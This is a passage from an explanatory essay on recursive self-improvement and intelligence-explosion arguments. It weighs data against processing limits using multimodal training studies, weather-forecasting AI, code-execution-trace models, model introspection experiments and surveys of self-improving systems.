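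He also suggested that an AI with human-level intelligence that could read extremely fast would learn a great deal as soon as someone let it loose on the internet. This would be a gain from data, since people had already made the observations and written them down. One participant in the reading group doubted that the AI would find much left to read, because developers would probably have used the internet to teach earlier, less intelligent versions. Another answered that a weaker system might be unable to read at all until a late breakthrough. Language models have since confirmed the first participant's doubt, because they learned to read by training on enormous amounts of internet text. A better model can still learn more from the same pages, but the sudden gain from first reading them came early.

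### Benthall's four factors

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used Bostrom's formula to argue that self-modification alone would not produce an explosion. He first considered the case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the AI finds the easiest improvements first. An AI that becomes twice as intelligent can then put in twice the effort, but each improvement takes twice as much, so its intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

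To find out whether recalcitrance really is high, Benthall examined a single ability, prediction. He chose it because getting more intelligent at anything, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at predicting it. His ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is the probability the system gives hypothesis H before seeing the data D, and P(H|D) is the probability it gives H afterwards. Benthall identified four ways to improve such a predictor.

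| Factor | What would improve it | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calculating the formula with smaller errors | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Finding a faster way to calculate it | The computer's hardware |
| Prior | Starting from expectations closer to the truth | The system has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without data |
| Data | Getting more informative observations | No fixed limit, but the system has to interact with whatever it is observing |

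More data can make predictions worse if the sample is biased. Hardware limits a predictor's speed. Benthall concluded that a predictor trying to improve itself would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. If these became harder to find as the system advanced, its progress would slow. He suggested that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls computing hardware and stored data.

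Accuracy and speed have real limits, but an AI could start very far from them. Suppose a prediction depends on a hundred unknown yes-or-no facts. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all. Practical systems therefore have to approximate, and a better approximation method can improve them greatly. Benthall writes that recalcitrance becomes infinite at the limit, but this is true of any limit. To show that self-improvement soon stops, he would have to show that an AI starts near the limit.

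Benthall's point about data is sounder, since rewriting code cannot supply a missing observation. But a system that needs data from the world does not always need a person to provide it, as the robot that flicks water at a pan shows. Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as "Unknown" and says his is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. He establishes that an improving predictor needs inputs, but not how fast it can get them.

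### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the octopus

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a brain is only one part of intelligence. He said that improving it would not help much if the body and surroundings stayed the same, just as speeding up a conveyor belt would not speed up a whole factory. In his view, intelligence could grow only through "a co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment".

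Chollet asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in an octopus's body. A human brain is adapted to hands that grasp and eyes that move with a head, so it might not learn to control eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He also cited children who grow up without human company and never acquire language. He added that even exceptionally intelligent people do not solve all the problems of their time, which suggests that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do.

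Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. He agreed that a mind needs some experience to master a new problem, but saw no reason it should need much. He argued that if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body, the delay would hardly matter. People already learn to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them for. Given an octopus-like robot, they could use Chollet's own Keras library to train a program to control it.

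He thought the isolated children showed that human brains had evolved to depend on growing up around other people, as babies always have. An engineer designing a mind could build in more from the start. Exceptional people all have brains of nearly the same size and design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that isn't evidence about whether humans can.

His main example was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner, which also learned without human games and reached superhuman strength at Go within three days. This is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without a long human education. But it played about 4.9 million games against itself in that time, and its programmers had supplied the exact rules, so every game was a reliable test. A single robot practising with a real octopus body, at one attempt a minute, would need more than nine years to make as many attempts. A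 good simulator could speed this up, but someone would have to learn enough about octopus bodies and water to build one. Whether "some experience" takes three days or a decade depends heavily on how fast the machine can practise in its environment.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's reply points out that the real world contains far more regularity than a random choice from all possible worlds. A simple rule for predicting a possibly biased coin illustrates the difference. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of heads:

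(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. It can learn any fixed bias, so it works in many more situations than a rule that always gives 73%. But if the coin alternates between heads and tails for sixteen tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, while a person would notice the pattern and confidently predict heads.

This also shows a weakness in Benthall's treatment of the prior. The person and the rule have seen the same sixteen tosses, but the person does better because people can consider a hypothesis that the rule leaves out. A program that could rewrite its own prediction rule could add that hypothesis, check it against the tosses it had already seen, and improve without collecting more. Benthall could fairly reply that the data justified the change, but the program had to modify itself to use them.

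Chollet's remaining argument was that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design, and that science, which already improves its own tools, advances at a roughly constant rate because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the process. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, but had only ordinary access to computers and could run no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, that would mean thinking takes up about 98% of the work. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up research at most fivefold, and a full fivefold gain would put the computers' share at 80%. The two shares total more than 100%, so they can't both be right unless researchers change how they work, which they probably would. The figures are rough guesses, but either speed-up would be enormous, even though faster thinking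 would still leave part of the work unshortened.

Chollet claimed that self-improving systems advance only linearly. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially. He accepted that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, but blamed human bureaucracy. The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule because people have found ways around one bottleneck after another. But they needed new instruments as well as new ideas to do so, as in Hall's example of science.

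Chollet later gave a different reason to expect limits, in a post that Towell quotes and mostly rejects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where each correction eventually makes little difference. If the ratio measures how well a mind turns experience into skill, an AI near the best value would gain little from redesigning how it learns but might still gain a great deal from a new sensor. Self-improvement through redesign would then have a limit, but the comparison doesn't show how close existing minds are to it.

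## 2020 to 2026: training on images, sound and signals humans cannot sense

Benthall and Chollet expected an AI's data and surroundings to limit it however well it could redesign itself, but neither had an experiment showing how much a new source of data adds. Researchers have since measured this by training two networks that are alike except that one also receives pictures, radar readings or some other extra signal, and comparing the results.

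### How a signal becomes vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every later layer of the network works on these vectors. To take in another kind of signal, the network needs only a way to turn pieces of that signal into vectors of the same length.

In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network designed for text could recognise pictures if they first cut each picture into square patches. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, use patches 32 pixels wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list p of 3,072 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a table of learned weights, W, to get the vector v:

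v = Wp

If each vector has 2,048 numbers, W contains about 6.3 million weights. A picture 1,024 pixels wide and high becomes 1,024 vectors, which join the same sequence as the surrounding words. W starts with random values, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network to predict the text better. After training, a patch of striped fur might produce a vector that makes the word "tiger" more likely.

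Software typically cuts a sound recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how strong each band of frequencies is in each slice. DNA is even simpler, since each of its four letters can be a token. A thermal image can go through the same steps as a photograph, with one reading per pixel instead of three. These methods work even if no human can perceive the signal. The readings are the channel, and the weights that interpret them are the modality. The networks learn these weights from data, whereas Yudkowsky had expected programmers to design much of each modality by hand.

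### What pictures add to a language model

Wu's team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent, trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text. They then repeated the training with up to 75 billion extra tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The average score on 16 text tests hardly changed. But the models trained on pictures did better on mazes and maps described only in words, and their advantage grew with model size. With the largest share of pictures, a model needed an estimated 17% more computing to predict ordinary text as well as a text-only model did.

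This experiment can't show that the pictures caused the improvement, because the extra data also contained captions, which often mention where things are. In October 2026, the team removed that doubt in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by training pairs of models on exactly the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received the same number of identical blank vectors. For example, both models would read the caption "the cat is under the table", but only one would also receive the picture of the cat.

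The models trained with pictures and those trained with blanks predicted ordinary text almost equally well, differing by no more than about 0.13%, and their averages on 15 general language tests were close. But on 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.25% after training with pictures and 39.87% after training with blanks. The gains were most consistent in locating objects, following routes and planning.

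In one of the planning tests, a model must list the moves that would stack loose blocks into a given tower. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of these problems and its twin solved 21.0%. For a ten-block tower, the first model gave a correct list of 18 actions in all four attempts, working from the bottom up. Its twin failed all four times, and on its first attempt it stopped after placing three blocks. But the model trained with pictures broke the rules about twice as often, for instance by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Training with pictures seems to have helped the model to work out what the finished tower should look like, but not to follow the rules while building it.

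Each model was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the gap. The gap was also uneven, at 3.6 points for one of the smallest models and 1.2 for the second largest. Still, the pattern matches the team's earlier result that pictures helped with reasoning about space, even on questions without pictures, and did little for reasoning in general. Model size mattered much more than pictures did. Among the models trained with blanks, the spatial score rose from 15% in the smallest to 40% in the largest.

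*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used more data. It compared a text-only model with one that was also trained on 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images and records of actions. The added data barely affected performance on text. After both models were trained to answer questions about pictures, the one with the broader training answered better, as one would expect on a task that uses images.

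Better reasoning can also improve what a model does with pictures. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a model that could already process images and was then trained further on written reasoning alone. Its scores rose notably on visual problems that required reasoning, but hardly at all on simple factual questions about pictures. Like the kitchen robot that learned to notice steam, the model got more out of images it could already process.

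Models often miss information in the input they already receive. In *Can you SPLICE it together?* (2025), people and models had to put pieces of a video in the right order. Written descriptions of the pieces helped the models significantly but did not help the people, who had evidently seen what they needed in the video. The models had received the same video, so a better ability to interpret it would have helped them, but a new camera would not have.

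### LeCun's count of bytes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that text carries too little information to produce human-level intelligence, however well a system processes it. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a language model with a four-year-old child. The model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child had been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow through the optic nerves at 20 million bytes a second:

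16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child had received more than fifty times as much data as the model through the eyes alone. In later talks, LeCun lowered his estimate of the visual data rate to 2 million bytes a second and raised his estimate of the training text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. These figures give the child about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 0.9 × 10¹⁴, a lead of roughly a quarter.

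Even a firm figure would be a poor guide to how much either of them could learn, because bytes measure raw data. At the lower rate, an hour of looking at a blank wall sends 7 billion bytes through the optic nerves and teaches almost nothing. A short report of how far starlight bent during an eclipse takes a few thousand bytes and can help decide between two theories of gravity. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant, but replies that redundancy allows a system to learn by predicting one part of its data from another. This is reasonable, though it makes the byte count less important. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason, with the help of touch and hearing.

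The experiments with blank pictures don't test LeCun's proposal, although their results seem to count against it. The pictures didn't change general language ability, even though a patch takes 3,072 bytes, about a thousand times as many as a token of text. But the models were small, saw only still pictures, and were trained only to predict text. LeCun wants systems to learn from video by predicting what will happen next, in terms of abstract features rather than individual pixels. The result is a "world model", which a system can use to work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

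LeCun's recent case for world models also has a different basis. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humans are specialists who seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Bats and other animals, for example, can find their way by echoes. The paper proposes judging an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, including ones humans can't do. Learning quickly requires strong assumptions about the world, and the paper suggests a system could acquire these by predicting parts of its data and building world models.

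In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, the AI researcher Benjamin Spiegel agreed that text is not enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), but denied that adding more kinds of data would fix the problem. He thought AGI would have to handle physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He suspected that language models learn rules about symbols instead of a model of the world, and that joining them to separate modules for pictures and sound would not change this. He wanted researchers to start with a system that acts in its surroundings and let the handling of images or words develop from that.

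One piece of evidence against Spiegel's view is that a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves formed an internal record of the board. He replied that, unlike sweeping a floor, playing Othello can be done entirely with pen and paper.

Mathematics is like Othello in this respect, and models that reason in text have become extremely good at it. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. It needed Lean, but not a camera. Such results don't refute Spiegel's argument, which was about problems that don't come in symbols, but they make it hard to maintain that text teaches only shallow rules.

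Models do less well when a task continues while they think. In a set of games and web tasks that Clark also describes, the best model had a 36% success rate in real time, while strong reasoning models reached 70% or even 80% when the tasks could be paused. For these tasks, faster thinking would help more than another sense.

Untying a knot would be different, because the fingers hide the rope from a camera. Meta has built a thin glove that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object blocks the view. It could supply the touch data that Spiegel's examples require, but Clark gives no results for a model trained on its recordings.

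### Radar, microwaves and rain

Weather forecasting offers better evidence about unfamiliar senses. Satellites measure infrared and microwave radiation that people can't see, and forecasters regularly test how much each instrument contributes by running their systems without it.

*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) describes Global MetNet, a network that predicts rain over the next few hours. A version that also received readings from ground radar was significantly more accurate in the United States, Europe and Japan, where those readings came from. In regions with little radar, the two versions performed identically. Radar helped most in the first eight hours. It shows where rain is falling now, which becomes less useful as the rain moves on. When the developers removed the output of a conventional weather model, accuracy fell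 mostly beyond six hours.

*Prithvi-Precip* (2026) found a similar limit for satellite readings, which improved rain forecasts mainly in the first 40 hours or so. Leaving out one microwave instrument did not improve the forecasts, so its readings did no harm, but they may have repeated information from other instruments. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that leaving out any one satellite instrument generally made its estimate of the current weather less accurate. A new sensor should be more useful to a system that cannot get the same information another way.

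Forecasters have also found new value in old sensors. For years they threw away satellite readings from cloudy and rainy areas because their models couldn't represent clouds well enough. *From space to forecast*, by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains how better methods made these readings some of the centre's most valuable. They are a real example of the steam on the pan. The centre adds new channels too. *ECMWF adds cloud radar data into global forecasting system in world first* (King, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it began using a satellite radar that measures the inside of clouds.

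### An extra day of hurricane warning

Forecasters measure progress in lead time, which lets them compare gains from better processing with gains from better instruments. If a new system's three-day forecasts are as accurate as the old system's two-day forecasts, it has gained a day. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported a gain of about a day for tropical cyclones, such as hurricanes.

The model gained this extra day without a new instrument. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that the network starts from two recent "analyses" by ECMWF, six hours apart. An analysis is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF makes it by combining a short forecast with readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as input for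 the next step, and repeats this to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Separate software follows each storm through the forecast, starting from its observed position.

Alet and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024, the model could forecast a storm's path 27 hours further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model before the average error reached 300 km. Both rely on the same network of instruments. The physics-based forecasts had taken about a decade to gain 22 hours. One of the paper's referees, who had independently tested the new model's live forecasts, writes in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that they predicted a storm's strength better than existing models did.

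The model learned from almost four decades of past analyses and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. The storm records improved its forecasts of a storm's path only slightly. They helped more with strength, because the network learned from them to predict a storm's winds directly, instead of leaving other software to estimate the winds from the predicted weather. The model also works on a grid of 28 km squares, much coarser than specialists had thought necessary for predicting strength, and Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why this is enough. People designed and trained the network, so it did not improve itself, but its results show how much a system might gain by better processing the observations it already has. The data-processing inequality allows such gains as long as the observations contain the necessary information.

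Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF ran a stricter test in *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026). They compared the centre's physics-based system, the IFS, with its AI system, the AIFS, starting both from identical analyses. Most of the errors studied were 10% to 25% smaller in the AIFS than in the IFS. They then removed one class of observations at a time, such as all microwave readings from satellites, and ran both systems again.

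They report the losses as percentages, but *HealDA* (2026) reports one in hours. HealDA is an AI system that produces an analysis directly from observations. Its developers removed "Level 2" products, which are quantities such as wind speed that other software has already calculated from raw instrument readings.

| Change | Observations | Effect on lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's model replaces ECMWF's physics-based storm forecasts | Same network of instruments | Gains about 27 hours for a storm's path |
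| AIFS replaces IFS, around day five | Identical analyses | Gains about 12 hours in the north, 24 in the south and 36 in the tropics |
| HealDA runs without Level 2 products | One class removed | Loses about 3 to 6 hours |

None of these studies makes this comparison, which is rough because the rows cover different regions and different aspects of the weather. It suggests that the change of method helped several times as much as the one class of observations. The percentages in Bormann and colleagues' study support the same conclusion, because the AIFS's advantage was larger than its extra losses when observations were missing.

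This does not make processing more important than observation overall. When forecasters remove one instrument, the others make up for part of the loss, and none of the ECMWF runs removed every satellite. A system with no current observations could do little better than predict the usual weather for the season. The figures come from a field with many overlapping senses, where adding or removing one makes a modest difference. A robot that has only a camera would gain much more from a sensor that detects whether a pan is hot.

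Better processing also seems to make observations more valuable. The AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the IFS when observations were missing, and in the tropics, where its advantage was greatest, its percentage loss could be twice as large. A poor starting point does proportionally more damage to a system that makes fewer errors of its own. But the AIFS may also have done badly because the altered analyses differed from those it had trained on. When HealDA's developers removed the Level 2 products without retraining it, its error rose by 10% to 20% for most quantities, and retraining without them recovered much of the loss. Bormann and colleagues did not retrain the AIFS, so their figures may overstate how much it depends on the missing observations.

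## 2020 to 2026: models that read code and report on their own internals

A computer can easily record what a program does at every line as it runs. Researchers now train language models on such records, and these models are the closest thing so far to the sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed in 2000.

### From program text to execution traces

A language model learns to program much as it learns English, by predicting the next token in a great deal of text. This teaches it what code usually looks like, and also something about what code does, since programmers write comments, tests and bug reports that mention results. But code rarely states the value of each variable as the program runs. Suppose a function sets y to 1 and then loops over i = 0, 1 and 2, adding y × i to y each time. The value of y stays at 1, then rises to 2 and then to 6, but a reader has to work this out from the code.

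An execution trace is a record of such a run. Anyone with enough time could derive it from the listing and the input, so a trace mainly saves the model from having to compute it. After training, the model again receives only the listing, so trace training builds a modality without adding a channel.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team used this method at large scale for Code World Model, a network with 32 billion weights (*CWM*, 2025). Each trace starts with the source code and a marker for where the run begins. It then alternates between the values of the local variables and the next line to run, until the run ends. An ellipsis replaces any value that hasn't changed. The traces leave out global variables and outside effects, such as writing to a file. The model predicts each piece from those before it, so it must learn both which line runs next and what that line does.

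The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, using inputs generated partly by random variation and partly by another language model. It also traced programming contest solutions and the automated tests of real software projects. Code World Model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general material, about 30% of it code. It then trained on 5 trillion more, 30% of which came from the traces and a second new dataset that records 3 million attempts by AI agents to repair software, including failed ones.

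To find out what each dataset contributed, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion weights on different mixtures:

| New training data | Predicts a function's output | Finds an input for a given output | Fixes faults in real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Traces and repair attempts | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Traces improved models' predictions of outputs by 29 points but did not improve their repair of software. If understanding existing code were the main difficulty in fixing it, some of that gain should have carried over, so the result favours Hall, who thought a sense for code would help little. But agents that repair software can also run it, so they can observe what a line does instead of predicting it. The gain may also not have carried over because the prediction test uses very short functions, while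 real projects are large.

The finished model was also much better at predicting a function's result when it worked through the program step by step. It was right 58.1% of the time when it had to give the result in a single step, in the trace format, and 87.7% of the time when it wrote out the whole trace. Ordinary written reasoning reached 94.3% but used more than twice as many tokens. In this respect Code World Model is closer to a human reviewer than to the AI Yudkowsky had imagined, which would see all the code at once.

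The method also differs from his proposal to run each line on about a hundred chosen inputs and a thousand random ones. His AI would run the code it was reading, while Meta's model predicts what new code will do, based on what it learned from other code Meta ran beforehand. Prediction works on code that is unfinished or can't run, but unlike an actual run, it can be wrong about what the program does. Each trace also follows only one input. In the program that prints customers' names, a trace for a real customer shows a name but doesn't reveal that 30 in a thousand random numbers cause a crash. A computer could run a short function on all 1,100 inputs almost instantly. Code World Model's traces averaged 497 tokens in the prediction test, so 1,100 of them would take about 550,000 tokens, four times what the model can process at once.

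### Skipping ahead, and losing track

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained Code World Model further so that it could skip steps. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. The new model predicts what the programmer would find there without writing out the lines in between. When it jumped straight to a function's result, it was right 77.9% of the time, almost 20 percentage points above the original model, and 83.2% of the time when the prompt included the line that returns the result. It was wrong more often when it skipped more steps. Most of its errors were in the values of variables, while it predicted fairly reliably which line would run.

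The model can also work backwards from a result to an input that would produce it. Many inputs may produce the same result, just as many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so Beck and colleagues accepted any input that worked. The model found one for 66.5% of the functions. This could help an AI search for inputs that make a program crash.

In *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026), the original model made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and several other kinds of data, though there were only ten examples of each. On text, the model averaged 95.3% accuracy for single operations. If errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of five-step chains right, but it got only 25% right.

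Rahmani attributes this to how the model receives text. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they fall into different tokens, so a model asked to split the longer string at "-." may fail to find the separator. The tokens still contain every character, so a better modality could fix this without adding information.

On long runs, the model had a different problem, which was losing its place in the program. In a test that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually miscopied the next line of the program, which made everything after that wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model could still apply the rules with 90% accuracy after 128 steps.

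### The same program in two orientations

Yudkowsky's test for a sense for code was whether it could perceive a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program as the same piece of code. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair as an example in a set of 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, judged 78% of all pairs correctly and 84.2% of those in which the two programs used different algorithms, where guessing would give 50%. It did worst on programs for graphics chips, correctly judging only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones, so it seems to have taken differences in appearance as a sign of different behaviour.

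By October 2026 some simpler tests of this kind had become too easy. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five small changes to short Python programs. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the original and changed programs were equivalent for 99.69% of the pairs. When the two behaved differently, it identified the responsible change 93.5% of the time. Without an instruction to reason in writing first, it did so only 37% to 44% of the time, so what looks like perception is again mostly step-by-step work.

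No model could list all the changes in a workable order for more than 39.27% of the pairs. Saghatchian and colleagues conclude that models understand changes to code less well than their high scores on equivalence suggest. The results on identifying the harmful change support that conclusion better than the results on listing every edit, because a programmer can understand what two programs do without being able to reconstruct the edits that turned one into the other.

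A model can also reach a correct verdict with a bad argument. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, describe two programs that draw the same fractal but reset their variables at different moments. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but part of its argument was that two of the variables always match between the programs at the start of the main loop. In one run, on the second pass, both variables are 0 in one program but 5 and 0 in the other.

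Wang and colleagues therefore asked for proofs that software could check. They used 200 pairs in two small languages, one with strange symbols and one that also reversed the meaning of every condition. All the pairs were equivalent, so a model could score full marks on the verdicts by always giving the same answer. The proofs are better evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol produced an acceptable one for 94% of the pairs at the first attempt. Opus 5.5 managed only 54.5%, largely because many of its answers were in the wrong format, but reached 97.5% after the checker pointed out its errors. (The checker followed loops only up to a fixed number of rounds, so these are not proofs for every possible run.)

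The reversed conditions are relevant to an old worry that the sense for code might work only on code in a familiar style. When the models gave verdicts without formal proofs, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 83% in the reversed language, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna's fell from 91% to 66%. GPT-6.1 Sol got every pair right in both languages. An unfamiliar style makes the task harder, but a strong enough model can overcome this by reasoning from the rules.

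### Does programming need a whole mind?

Hall had argued that a machine able to program would have to be able to do everything else. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript software Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or a hundred a minute over an eight-hour day, too fast for one person to read carefully.

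Hall's claim is hard to defend in its strict form, because the same kind of model can translate half a million lines of code and still fail most tasks that keep changing while it thinks. Yudkowsky was right that an AI could become very good at programming before it matched people at everything else. Translation slightly overstates the AI's programming ability, since the old program already determines what the new one should do. But most of the work is understanding existing code, which is where Yudkowsky expected the AI to have an advantage.

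But he expected the advantage to come from a dedicated sense, and on this point Hall was closer to right. The AI systems that program best are general language models, which learned from text on every subject and use the same weights for code as for everything else. Even Code World Model was trained on trillions of tokens of general text before it was trained on traces. Programming doesn't seem to require every human ability, but so far the systems that do it well have also had broad knowledge and general reasoning.

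### Can a model detect its own states?

A seed AI would also have to understand itself. Reading the code that runs a language model explains little about the model's behaviour, which depends mostly on its billions of weights and on its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A model can write that it is uncertain or having a thought, but it could have learned to write such sentences from human text. To test whether they describe its internal state, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model.

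In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported a thought in control trials with nothing inserted, so a habit of answering yes does not explain its successes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adds that the ability depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the layer involved.

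Other experiments compare a model with an outside observer. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even after the second had trained on examples of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on judgements about grammar and did not find this advantage. A model could predict a similar model's judgements as well as its own. Models could also estimate how much randomness a setting had introduced into their output, but they did equally well for another model's output, so they probably inferred it from the text.

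Song and colleagues propose a useful standard, which is that introspection should give a system knowledge of its own states that is more reliable or easier to get than an outsider's. The evidence that models meet this standard is mixed, but there is better evidence that they contain some usable information about themselves. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found internal signals that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't, and changing those signals changed how often the model made things up. But detecting a state does not give a model control over it. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which models learned to detect inserted activations but could not stop those activations from influencing them.

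A detector that rarely gives false alarms is useful to a system trying to improve itself, even if it misses four cases in five. But Lindsey could detect every case by measuring the activations directly with software. An AI with access to the same software could do this too, and would then be studying itself through a sensory channel, as a doctor can examine an X-ray of their own hand. It would still have to work out what the measurements meant.

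### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues give introspection a much larger role, proposing that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate itself. They base the idea on von Neumann's critical size for machines that build other machines. Below that size, a machine can build only something simpler than itself.

His design has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller. The tape describes all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can reproduce in the same way.

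For software, Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. They rely on a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene. Let f be any procedure that always finishes and turns one program into another. Then there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ stands for what program e computes. One consequence is that a program can obtain its own complete source code and work on it. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version that does the same. The step limit ensures that each simulation ends.

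They also offer a proof that a self-contained program able to redesign any part of itself must contain a full description of itself and a way to read it. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because a model can't inspect all its weights. Code World Model, for example, has 32 billion weights and can process 131,072 tokens at once. If each weight took one token, the model could read only about one in 244,000 of its weights at a time.

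The analogy is weaker than it looks. A full self-description is easy to provide, since a program that prints its own code can fit on one line of Python. Improvement in the next version comes from the scoring and the modification, and Kleene's theorem doesn't supply either. If the score rewards length, the program will grow, like Mahoney's trivial one that printed ever larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues accept that their design does not guarantee better performance, so it is hard to see why having a full self-description should mark the point where decline turns into progress.

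Von Neumann's copier also doesn't understand the tape. A file of weights is already a tape of this kind, and a computer can copy it exactly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can reflect on numerical weights only approximately, so errors would build up. Such errors may affect what the model believes about its weights, but they don't affect the copied file. An AI with permission could copy the file, alter the copy, test it and keep it if it did better, without being able to sense its own activations. They might object that this system is not self-contained because it depends on an operating system, but von Neumann's machine also depended on its surroundings, since it floated in a container with a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts.

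Living things also fit the proposal poorly. A bacterium carries a description of itself and copies it, as von Neumann's design requires, but it does not simulate itself. Its descendants have improved anyway, because natural selection favoured the changes that helped. Self-simulation might make improvement much faster, since blind changes to billions of weights would mostly do harm, as EURISKO's changes to unlabelled Lisp did. An AI that knew which weights did what could avoid most of the harmful changes. But that advantage could grow gradually with self-knowledge, and Kleene's theorem does not imply a threshold.

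## 2023 to 2026: systems that improve themselves and AI that does AI research

Since 2023, researchers have mostly built self-improving systems that change parts that are easier to work with than their weights, such as written instructions and program code. Other systems change their weights indirectly, by producing new material to train on, and few edit them directly.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems, about three-quarters of them from 2026. They sort the systems by what improves: the model's behaviour in use, its weights, the evaluator that decides what counts as better, or the research process that produces new models. They also look at who checks each improvement. In nearly all the work, an automatic test judges the changes and people audit the results. In the rest, either a person reviews every change or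 the system does everything alone.

### What the systems change

The text around a model is the easiest thing to change. In a 2023 method called Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. The improvement is lost when the task ends because the model itself has not changed. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored each new skill as a short program it could reuse.

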